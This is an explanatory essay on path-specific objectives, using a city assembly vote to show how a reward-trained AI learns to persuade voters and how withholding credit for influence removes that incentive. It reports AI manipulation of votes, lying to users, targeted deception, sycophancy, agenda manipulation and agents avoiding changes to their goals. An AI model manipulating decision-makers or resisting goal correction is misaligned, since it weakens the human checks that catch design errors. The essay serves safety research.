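# Training an AI to ignore its influence on votes: path-specific objectives and collective decisions

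## How an AI rewarded for results comes to steer a vote

A path-specific objective scores an AI system's actions by counting some of their effects and ignoring others. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a number called the reward measures how well things turned out, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Normally the reward takes in everything an action led to. Under a path-specific objective, effects that run through some protected part of the world don't count towards the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed the idea, with content recommenders as a leading example. A system that picks posts for people can get a high reward by catering to their tastes or by making those tastes more predictable.

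The same problem arises with voters. Suppose an AI system works on a public project that an elected body must first approve, and also briefs the members of that body. Its reward depends on how the project turns out, which depends on the vote, which depends in part on what the system tells the members. The system may therefore learn to campaign even though nobody has asked it to, and there is a fairly simple way to predict this.

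### Causal influence diagrams

The method uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the things that can vary in a situation and whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop. A decision node stands for the choice made by the agent, which here is the AI system. A reward node, also called a utility node in the literature, stands for what the agent tries to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe the variable the arrow comes from before it chooses.

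*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the reward. The user's activity also affects fitness, but the system receives only a step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram has an arrow from activity to step count and another from step count to the decision.

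Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a trained system will do, given its objective and surroundings. The paper's most important concept for votes is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive when it can gain reward by influencing a variable that lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward.

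An agent has this incentive only if influencing the variable would benefit it and it is able to do so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if no move can bring that about, the potential gain does not explain how the program plays.

The formal definition in *Agent Incentives* puts both requirements into one comparison. Take an agent that follows a best possible policy $\pi^*$ (a policy is a rule for choosing, given what the agent observes). Write $U$ for its reward and $X$ for the variable in question. Now imagine that $X$ alone behaves as if the agent had made some other decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision goes on affecting everything else. Call the resulting reward $U_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every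 optimal policy, some $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where both averages take as given what the agent has observed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that touches the world only through $X$ and one that touches it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the incentive is there.

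We can check this from the diagram alone. *Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. In the content recommender, the posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks the system receives as reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions. For instance, a more emotional user may click more predictably, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings will earn more reward.

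A diagram with such a path "admits" the incentive, which means that some choice of numbers would produce it, though the actual numbers might not. If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its results are only as reliable as the arrows in the diagram.

### The assembly example

A city assembly is about to vote on a flood barrier. An AI system briefs the members before the vote and does the engineering for the barrier if they approve it. Its reward is the value of the outcome to the city, on a scale that the designers chose:

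| | River rises | River stays low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| No barrier | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The two states of the river are equally likely, and neither the AI nor the assembly knows which is coming. The assembly votes yes half the time after a neutral briefing and 80% of the time after a persuasive one. In both cases the vote is unrelated to what the river will do, so the persuasive briefing leaves members no better informed.

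The AI also has some spare effort. It can use this to make the briefing persuasive, or it can brief neutrally and improve the engineering, which makes the barrier worth 2 more if it is built.

In the diagram, the AI's action has arrows to the vote and to the quality of the engineering. The vote, the engineering quality and the river each have an arrow to the reward. The vote is therefore on a directed path from the AI's action to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the vote. Engineering quality is on another such path, the one the designers intended.

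Unlike the vote, the river is outside the AI's influence. Given a persuasive briefing, the average reward is 12.8 if the river rises and 4.8 if it stays low, so the AI would get more reward in a flood. But no arrow runs from its action to the river, so it cannot act on that preference. If the same AI controlled sluice gates upstream, there would be such an arrow, and the AI would have a reason to open the gates.

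Now for what the AI actually does under the ordinary objective, the score that counts all of an action's effects, including those that run through the vote. Each option is worth the chance of a yes times the value of a barrier, plus the chance of a no times the value of having none:

- Neutral briefing: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$
- Persuasive briefing: $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$
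- Neutral briefing and better engineering: $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$

So the agent persuades. The formal definition agrees with the path test here, because the persuading agent would average 7 instead of 8.8 if the vote alone behaved as it would after a neutral briefing.

The result holds for a range of numbers. The agent prefers persuasion to better engineering whenever persuasion can push the chance of a yes above two thirds. Better engineering would have to add more than 3.6 to the value of a built barrier before the agent preferred it, because half the time the assembly votes no and the work is wasted. If the agent could do both, it would still brief persuasively while also engineering well, for an average of 10.4. Good engineering even increases the gain from persuasion, since a yes then leads to a more valuable barrier.

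The persuasive briefing makes the barrier more likely, which can do harm if the designers' reward table is wrong. According to that table, a barrier is much better on average than doing nothing. But suppose the designers overlooked that the barrier would cut off a riverside district, and that a barrier beside a low river is really worth −12. A barrier then averages 2, less than the 4 for doing nothing. The agent's reward still comes from the old table, so it still persuades, and the city's true average falls from 3 to 2.4. The members might have known about the district, so their vote was a check on the designers' mistake, and the agent had a reason to weaken that check.

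### Whether training finds the route

An optimal agent would act on its incentives. A real system might not, either because it never finds the strategy or because its earlier safety training restrains it. Experiments on language models suggest that neither possibility offers much protection.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their tests. They had it talk to users played by other language models and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for especially good or bad conversations. They then trained it towards the conversations with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle.

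One of their settings has nearly the same diagram as the assembly. A user who is unsure about doing something harmful, such as taking up smoking, asks the model for advice and then decides. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model's reward therefore depended on someone else's decision, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

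The effect appeared even when the researchers made only 2% of users in a therapy-style setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

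The people were simulated, and the paper acknowledges that the advice setting is unrealistic because harmful choices there reliably feel good. The results are better evidence that training can lead an AI to earn reward by influencing people's decisions than of how often it will.

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) described an experiment closer to voting, in which two small models wrote campaign statements for real candidates and were trained on the choices of simulated voters. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but those figures come from different models. After training, one Llama model won about 55% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. That increase is small, but it happened even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. These models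 were trained to win votes, whereas the assembly's AI aims only for a good outcome for the city and comes to use persuasion as a means to it.

Some evidence also comes from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which may have been one of several changes that together made the model sycophantic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of another public chatbot decided against training directly on predicted ratings, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Neither case involves a vote, but in both the model could influence the people who rated it.

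### Penalties, and withholding credit

The obvious response is to penalise the AI for persuading. The trouble starts when somebody has to write the penalty down.

Designers could penalize an AI for bringing about the wrong vote only if they had a list of right votes, and then the city wouldn't need to ask its assembly. Penalizing it for giving members the wrong opinions is no easier. Farquhar and colleagues call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task", and there may be no ranking of political views that would be ethical to build into a machine. Penalizing persuasive wording avoids ranking views, but designers must then distinguish persuading from informing, and a trained system will tend to adopt behavior that is only just permitted. Williams and colleagues saw this when they used a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training. In the booking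 setting, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking at all.

To discourage the agent from changing the vote, the designers could deduct from its score for every percentage point by which support departs from what a neutral briefing would have produced. But each percentage point of support for the standard barrier is worth 0.06 to the agent (a hundredth of the gap between 10 and 4), so if the deduction is smaller than that, the agent still scores higher by persuading voters than by briefing them neutrally.

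A larger penalty creates a different problem. Suppose support would reasonably rise to 60% if members heard about the better engineering. With a penalty of 0.10 per point, the agent averages $8.8 - 1 = 7.8$ if they hear about it and 8 if they don't, so it gains by keeping members from hearing about its good work. The penalty also leaves the path through the vote in the diagram. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make the general point in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that, under penalties of this kind, the agent still has an incentive to influence people's preferences and acquires a new one to stop them from changing.

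The alternative is to stop crediting the agent for the effects its actions have through the vote. The designers calculate the score as if the assembly had voted the way it would have after a neutral briefing, whatever the AI actually told the members. The agent can still raise its score through better engineering, but not by winning votes. Nobody has to decide which vote is right or which opinions members ought to hold. Ward and colleagues write that penalised agents "try not to influence", while agents under a path-specific objective "don't try to influence". The latter may still move votes by accident, for example with a clumsily worded briefing, and their score gives them no reason to avoid that.

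## Deciding which parts of a collective decision the AI may not use

Designers have to decide what counts as part of a vote before they can withhold credit for effects that run through it. An assembly's decision involves an agenda, a debate, the members' opinions and a count, and an AI could affect the outcome through any of these. Designers also need a good reason to put a part off limits, because the AI then gets no credit for any good it does through that part.

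### What makes a vote delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate when it is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). They split the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$, for which an ordinary reward is enough. In the assembly example, the vote belongs to $Z$, and the barrier and the river belong to $S$.

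Removing the reward for influencing $Z$ makes an agent safe only if $Z$ is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs are fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. Whether votes are stable in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of a vote.

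Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state can be subtle, and they don't all apply to votes equally well.

The state may be unordered, meaning that its possible values have no ethical ranking or that it would be wrong to build one into a machine. This is true of most votes, so designers can't simply penalise an AI for bringing about the wrong outcome.

A state may also be so vague that nobody trusts the designers to describe its ranking, even if one exists. Many people think a well-informed vote is better than an ill-informed one, but someone would still have to define "well-informed" for a machine.

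For some states, the restriction can't be enforced. If $Z$ is the machinery that produces the reward, an agent that alters it may also disable the penalty for doing so. This problem doesn't arise in the assembly example, because the designers wrote the reward table and the members' vote doesn't change it. It would arise if the assembly could vote to change the AI's goal.

Rewarding an AI for influencing the state may be illegal. The paper's example is the price of an asset, since deliberately influencing it can amount to market manipulation. With votes, the law mostly forbids particular methods of influence, such as bribing members or altering ballots. Persuasion is usually lawful, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe political influencing as legitimate so long as it complies with existing law.

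Finally, designers may choose not to reward an agent for something because they want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This is probably the best reason for protecting a vote, because it holds even if the designers' own ranking of the outcomes is correct. A city may want its assembly to decide what gets built and its engineers only to build it. This is still a choice, and another city might prefer an AI that argues its case.

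Designers can't avoid this by leaving the vote out of the reward. In the assembly example, the table gives no points for a yes vote itself, but the AI still campaigns.

### Votes that decide a policy and votes that set the AI's goal

A vote can decide what happens in the world, as when the assembly approves or rejects the barrier. It can also set the AI's goal. For example, the assembly might vote each year on whether the AI should put homes or the harbour first.

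When the vote decides a policy, cutting the path changes only the score, which is calculated using the vote expected under a default action, such as a neutral briefing. The real vote still determines whether anyone builds a barrier, and the AI has to work under whichever policy the members chose.

When a vote sets the AI's goal, the AI has an incentive to steer members towards a goal that is easy to achieve. If it can score 10 points when members tell it to put homes first and 6 when they tell it to put the harbour first, it gains 4 points by persuading them to choose homes over the harbour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of problem with a small grid world in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function favours rocks until the agent passes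 the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the reward settings. An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and it collects everything.

One remedy in the paper is for the agent to pursue the goal it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the city, that is the goal members would have chosen after, say, a neutral briefing. The AI can't gain by persuading anyone, but the members' real vote no longer governs it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real change to its reward function if the change would not have happened under the safe policy.

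This could easily go wrong in the city. Suppose the AI happens to find a crack in the harbour wall and reports it, and the members vote to put the harbour first. Under the safe policy, the AI would not have gone near the wall, so the members would not have known about the crack and would have voted to put homes first. The AI therefore follows that hypothetical vote and keeps putting homes first, and the members' actual vote has no effect.

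The solution is to treat the votes members have already cast as given, and to withhold credit from the AI only for influencing future votes. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At each moment, the agent judges the future by the reward function then in force.

That isn't quite enough, because an agent that foresees a change of goal has a reason to prevent it. Once its goal changes, it might undo what it does today. In the grid world, an agent that foresees this avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The city's AI would have a reason to keep the harbour off next year's agenda. So the agent must also plan as if its present goal will last. In the grid world, an agent that does this neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The drawback is that it doesn't prepare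 for changes, so it may spend one year building something and the next year taking it down.

The guarantee also depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. An assembly's vote rarely satisfies this assumption, because it is public and other people can act on it. If members vote to put homes first, builders may start work behind the planned wall before the AI has done anything, which may raise or lower the AI's score under its present goal. The AI then has a reason to influence the next vote. To prevent this, the designers have to score the AI by the goal that members last gave it and hold future votes at their default when they work out what happens later.

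### Which parts of the vote to protect

A vote involves several variables. A workable diagram might have nodes for the agenda, the information members receive, their beliefs, their preferences, their statements in debate, their ballots, the counting rule and the result. Information shapes beliefs. Beliefs and preferences shape what members say and how they vote, and what one member says can change what another believes. The agenda, the ballots and the counting rule together determine the result.

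An AI that schedules an assembly's votes can sometimes change the outcome even if its designers keep it from manipulating members' beliefs and preferences. Suppose a third of the members rank a barrier first, then a levee, then doing nothing. Another third rank the levee first, then nothing, then the barrier. The rest rank nothing first, then the barrier, then the levee. Each option beats one of the others by two to one. If the assembly first chooses between the levee and nothing, the levee wins and then loses to the barrier. If it first chooses between the barrier and the levee, the barrier wins and then loses to nothing. An AI that wants the barrier can therefore get it by scheduling the vote between the levee and nothing first.

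Protecting the result means the AI can no longer gain reward by using the agenda, the briefing, the debate or the count to change the result. But each of these may also affect the reward in ways that don't involve the result.

In the assembly example, with the chance of a yes held at 50% in the score, a persuasive briefing averages 7 and better engineering averages 8, so the agent does the engineering. Suppose that members who believe the persuasive briefing also waive an inspection, and that the time saved makes a built barrier worth 3 more on the designers' scale. Persuasion then averages $0.5 \times 13 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8.5$, so the agent goes back to persuading, even though it gets no credit for the extra yes votes.

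Other parts of the vote have bypasses of their own, and protecting each part has a cost:

| Part of the vote | A route that stays open if designers protect only the result | Useful work that loses its reward if they protect this part too |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Crowding out a hearing that would delay the works | Noticing that two proposals conflict |
| Information | A glowing report that also attracts outside money | Accurate briefings |
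| Beliefs | Convinced members waive inspections | Correcting members' mistakes |
| Preferences | Members who grow fond of the AI supervise it less | Very little |
| Statements in debate | Praise in the chamber persuades residents to sell their land | Helping members put their own case clearly |
| Ballots | A wide margin discourages legal challenges | Helping members avoid spoiling their ballots |
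| Counting rule | Little, if designers also protect the results of later votes | Pointing out that a rule is ambiguous |

If the designers protect everything, the AI gets no reward for anything it achieves through the assembly or for any of the work in the last column. An AI that briefs members would then have no reason to brief them well, which is a serious problem if informing them is most of its job.

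Some of these losses are unnecessary because the part being excluded isn't subtle. Everyone agrees that a correct count is better than an incorrect one, and a recount can check it. If an AI helps with the count, the designers should reward accuracy and restrict what the AI can access. Cutting the path through the count would only remove its incentive to count correctly. Some beliefs are similar, since members can be wrong about what a barrier costs. Preferences are at the other extreme, because it is hard to think of a case where an AI should be rewarded for changing what members want for their city.

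Farquhar and colleagues made a similar choice in their simulated content recommender. They barred it from using its influence on users' preferences but let it try to win users' loyalty, which they considered fine to earn through good service.

Designers can't tell from the diagram which parts of a decision the AI should be barred from using. Work on fairness has the same difficulty. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, describe a program that screens CVs, where an applicant's gender affects the prediction both directly and through the applicant's degree. They label the route through the degree fair and the direct route unfair. Someone who thinks that discrimination kept women out of certain degrees would label the routes differently without changing any arrows. In a city, the assembly itself is the natural body to decide which parts of its votes the AI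 may not use, preferably without a briefing from the AI.

### When citizens judge the AI by its results

Once designers have chosen what goes into $Z$, Farquhar and colleagues' construction removes two sets of arrows from the diagram used for scoring: those from the agent's actions to the delicate state ($A_t \to Z_{t+1}$) and those from the rest of the world to the delicate state ($S_t \to Z_{t+1}$). It removes both from the present decision onwards and leaves the past unchanged.

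The arrows from actions to votes must be removed because a briefing can change votes directly. It is harder to decide whether to remove the arrows from the rest of the world to votes, because the AI's work changes the city and citizens judge that work when they vote. If those arrows stay, an AI could still gain votes through its results.

To see how, suppose the city builds its barrier in two stages, and after the first stage the assembly votes on whether to fund the second, which is worth another 10 points. After ordinary work the chance of a yes is 50%. The AI has some spare effort in the first stage. It can strengthen the foundations, which adds 2 points and which nobody will notice. Or it can build a handsome promenade, which adds 1 point and raises the chance of a yes to 70%. Under the ordinary objective:

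- Foundations: $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$
- Promenade: $1 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8$

The AI builds the promenade mainly to win votes. It still builds it if the designers remove only the arrow from its actions to the vote, because the promenade's presence wins votes. If they also remove the arrow from the rest of the world to the vote, the score keeps the chance of a yes at 50%. The promenade is then worth only 6, so the AI strengthens the foundations instead.

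Citizens still react to events in this calculation, but only to those that would have happened under the default action. The default vote can therefore change because of a flood that the AI did nothing to cause, but not because of the AI's own successes and failures.

That is a loss, because citizens also use votes to report that something has gone wrong. Suppose the AI can take a shortcut in the first stage that saves money worth 1 point but leaves the basements along the river damp. The designers forgot to include basements in the reward table. Residents notice the damp, and the chance of a yes vote falls to 30%. Under the ordinary objective, the shortcut is worth $1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$, against 5 for doing the job properly, so the AI does the job properly. With the vote held at its default, the shortcut is worth 6, so the AI takes it.

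The basements could affect the AI's score only through the members' votes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect votes because votes can catch designers' mistakes. The members can still catch the mistake, but the AI no longer has a reason to avoid making it.

The AI still responds to votes once members have cast them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path, because it starts each decision from the actual state of the world. In the same way, if the assembly refuses to fund the second stage, the AI has no second stage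 to build. If the assembly orders new drains, the AI's next decisions start from that order. Citizens can still stop or redirect the AI, but it no longer has a reason to try to please them before they vote.

If the assembly votes often and the city can undo the damage, a correction after the fact may be good enough, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage is permanent. Even where the city can undo the damage, refusing to fund the second stage doesn't add basements to the reward table, so the AI will take the same shortcut on its next project unless the designers treat the lost vote as evidence of a flaw in the reward and fix it.

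Designers could keep the arrow from results to votes and cut only the one from actions to votes, since a path-specific objective can use any selection of arrows. But the promenade affects the vote through the same arrow as the damp basements, so keeping that arrow would let the AI use the promenade to influence votes again. Designers could split the results into what residents live with for years and what looks good on opening day, and keep only the arrow from the former. They would then have to judge which reasons for a vote are good, and much of the appeal of cutting the path was that it avoided that judgement.

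### A similar line in EU law

EU legislators make a comparable distinction in Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI. The Act permits these uses but imposes requirements such as risk assessment and human oversight. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

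These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone systems under Annex III, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry.

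The assembly's AI would probably fall outside point 8(b), since a vote within an assembly is neither an election nor a referendum. If the city held a local referendum on the barrier and the AI briefed residents, the point could apply, because the European Commission reads it as covering votes at every level, including local ones. But the system would have to be aimed at influencing voters, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The Commission's draft bases this test on the purpose that the provider specifies and treats the system's actual effect on voters as immaterial. A provider who built the AI to give neutral information and do engineering could therefore stay outside point 8(b), even if training had taught the AI to campaign.

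Farquhar and colleagues define intention differently. For them, an agent influences a vote intentionally if it has an incentive to influence the vote and does so, whatever its makers intended. By that definition, the persuading AI clearly influences the vote intentionally.

The exemption for indirect exposure also differs from the path test. The Commission's draft exempts an AI that writes slogans for a party to review and deliver, because the AI doesn't disseminate them itself. A causal influence diagram would still include the path from the AI through the party's staff to voters. If the AI's reward depended on the election result, the diagram would admit an incentive to influence voters.

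The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) broadly supports the draft, which the Commission expects to finalise by the end of 2026. However, it recommends that systems for analysing voter data count as high-risk when their output feeds directly into activities meant to influence voters. This change to how the draft treats some indirect tools would bring the legal test closer to following the path from the system to the vote.

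## Scoring actions as if the vote had not been influenced

Once designers have marked the vote as off limits, they need a training score that includes what the AI's engineering does for the city but leaves out what its briefing does to the vote. Both effects come from one action and end up in one outcome, so designers separate them with a method from research on cause and effect in medicine and law.

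### Effects along some paths and not others

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease, so the drug acts on the disease directly and may also act through the aspirin.

A researcher can isolate the direct part in two ways. One is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those who aren't. Pearl calls the difference a controlled effect. The other is to ask how the drug would work if each patient took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Pearl calls this a natural effect.

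A drug's natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is positive if the researcher fixes the aspirin dose at one tablet.

Write $x$ for taking the drug, $x^*$ for not taking it, $Y$ for recovery and $Z$ for aspirin intake. The average natural direct effect is

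$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The first term is recovery when the patient takes the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. The second is recovery without the drug.

For a vote, designers want the natural version. The controlled version would require them to fix a result, and an action's value would depend on which result they chose. Better engineering, for example, is worth 2 if they fix a yes and 0 if they fix a no. The natural version uses the mixture of yes and no that a neutral briefing would have produced, so the engineering is worth $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$. Pearl shows that in simple models like this one, the natural effect is always a weighted average of the controlled effects.

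Pearl also mentions a firm that is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to work out what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. The designers of the assembly's AI make a similar calculation, scoring the AI's action as if it were concealed from the assembly, even though it isn't.

In a larger diagram, holding a variable fixed may not be enough, because it can lie both on a path the designers want to count and on one they don't. Pearl's solution is to cut individual arrows. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that calculates it from its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The equation uses a parent's new value if the designers keep the arrow from that parent, and the value the parent would have had under the reference action if they cut it. The path-specific effect of an action is its total effect in this modified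 model. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) describes this as "turning the treatment off" along the unwanted paths.

A variable can therefore have two values in the same calculation. For example, the AI's action is a parent of both the vote and the engineering. The designers enter a neutral briefing as the action in the equation for the vote, and whatever the AI actually did in the equation for the engineering.

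### The objective and Proposition 1

Pearl used path-specific effects to measure things. Farquhar and colleagues made one the goal of an agent. They define the path-specific objective for an action as

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}},$$

where:

- $a$ is the action under consideration and $\bar a$ is the default action, such as a neutral briefing with ordinary engineering.
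- $\mathcal{U}$ is the return, meaning the sum of all the rewards.
- $G'$ is the diagram without the arrows that the designers cut, and $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect along the arrows that remain.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the causal model, which consists of the full diagram, an equation for each variable and the probabilities of chance events.
- $\pi$ is the policy that the calculation assumes for the AI's later actions.
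- $\epsilon$ stands for everything left to chance, such as the river and the members' moods. It is the same for $a$ and $\bar a$, so the comparison doesn't mix up the effect of an action with good luck.

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns the cut described earlier, which removes the arrows into the delicate state $Z$. It establishes that the remaining diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. It also gives a much simpler formula for the score. Up to an additive constant,

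$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

The right-hand side is the return when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values $Z_{\bar a}$ that it would have had under the default action. The constant is the return from the default action. It is the same for every action the agent considers, so it doesn't affect which one scores best.

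After the cut, no directed path leads from the agent's present action to any later value of $Z$, so no path can run from that action through a later $Z$ to the reward. The path test therefore rules out the incentive.

For the formula, we assume that later actions follow $\pi$, so the present action is the only choice left open. Once the designers set it to $a$ or $\bar a$, the model is an ordinary causal model and Pearl's definition applies. The cut has removed every route from the action to $Z$, so each equation that uses $Z$ receives $Z$'s default value. Every other variable responds to $a$ as usual. Adding up the rewards gives the right-hand side, and subtracting the return from the default action gives the path-specific effect.

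An agent that maximises this score in the real world behaves as if it were maximising an ordinary return in a world described by the cut diagram $G'$, so its incentives are the ones in that diagram.

### The scores in the assembly example

The default vote is a yes half the time, so the designers use 50% for every option:

| Option | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral briefing | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$ | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$ |
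| Persuasive briefing | $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$ | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$ |
| Neutral briefing and better engineering | $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$ | $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$ |

The agent now does the engineering. (These scores include the constant. Without it, they are 0, 0 and 1.)

If the persuasive briefing never turns a yes into a no, the missing 1.8 points for persuasion come entirely from cases where it turns a no into a yes. The assembly would then approve the barrier after either briefing 50% of the time, reject it after either briefing 20% of the time, and approve it only after the persuasive briefing the remaining 30% of the time. In that 30%, the persuaded members vote yes and the city gets a barrier worth 10 on average, but the designers record a no and a score of 4. A difference of 6 points in 30% of cases lowers the average score by 1.8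 points.

The cut lowers the agent's score on the ordinary objective from a possible 8.8 to 8. This loss of 0.8 grows with the agent's ability to persuade, and would reach 2 if the agent could guarantee a yes.

If the AI can persuade and do better engineering at once, the average score under the ordinary objective is 10.4, which is 3.4 more than for the neutral briefing. Better engineering with the vote at its default adds 1, and persuasion with ordinary engineering adds 1.8. The remaining 0.6 arises only because the extra yes votes lead to a better barrier. The path-specific objective credits the agent only with the 1 from better engineering.

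All of this assumes that the designers' reward table is right. In the earlier case of the overlooked riverside district, the table is wrong. Persuasion there gives the city a true average of 2.4, while better engineering raises the barrier's true value from 2 to 4 and gives the city $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. The cut therefore leaves the city better off by 1.6. Whether the cut is worth the loss it causes when the table is right depends on how far the designers trust their table compared with the members' judgement.

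### Using the score in training

Designers can't determine the score from what happens after a briefing. If members approve the barrier after a persuasive briefing, nobody can tell whether they would have approved it anyway. Pearl describes the same obstacle in medicine, where measuring a natural effect directly would require testing the same patients both with and without the drug.

So the designers need a simulation, or some other model of the assembly, in which they can run events twice. For each decision, they would:

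1. Start from the actual state of the world, run the model forward from the default action and record the votes.
2. Go back to the same state, run the model forward from the action under consideration and replace each vote with the recorded one. Everything else responds as usual.
3. Add up the rewards from the second run and train on that total instead of the ordinary return.

Choosing the default action and forecasting the votes is a separate problem. Whatever the designers choose, the forecast must not depend on anything the present action affects, or the incentive to influence the vote returns. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the forecast also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training converges to an optimal policy would no longer apply.

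When the AI makes more than one decision, the value of an action now depends on what it will do later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that in later steps the AI will follow the policy $\pi$ that it currently expects to follow. This leaves only the present decision to choose, and the designers can repeat the calculation at each step.

Suppose the AI can spend the year before the vote either compiling a file on what worries each member or drilling test holes, which would make the barrier worth 1 more if it is built. Neither affects the vote directly, but the AI expects that it would use the file to write the persuasive briefing. Under the ordinary objective, the file is worth 8.8 and the drilling is worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7.5$, so the AI compiles the file.

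The AI would still choose the file if the designers cut only the arrow from its present action to the vote, because the file affects the vote through next year's briefing. The cut therefore has to cover later actions too. With every later vote set to its default, the file is worth 7 and the AI drills instead. It gains nothing by preparing to persuade people, even if it assumes it will later persuade them.

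### No incentive, a penalty and a constraint

Farquhar and colleagues say their method creates an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. They distinguish this agent from one that tries not to influence the state and from one that tries to keep it constant. The three behave differently, though each may sound like a way to stop an AI from interfering with a vote.

In the earlier case, members who hear about the better engineering would raise their support to 60%. Suppose the AI could keep them from hearing about it, at a cost of 0.5.

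Under the path-specific objective, the AI scores 8 if members hear about the work and 7.5 if it hides the work, so it has no reason to hide anything. Support rises to 60%.

With the earlier penalty of 0.10 per percentage point, the AI scores 7.8 if members hear about its work and 7.5 if it hides the work, so it lets them hear only because of the points it would lose by hiding it.

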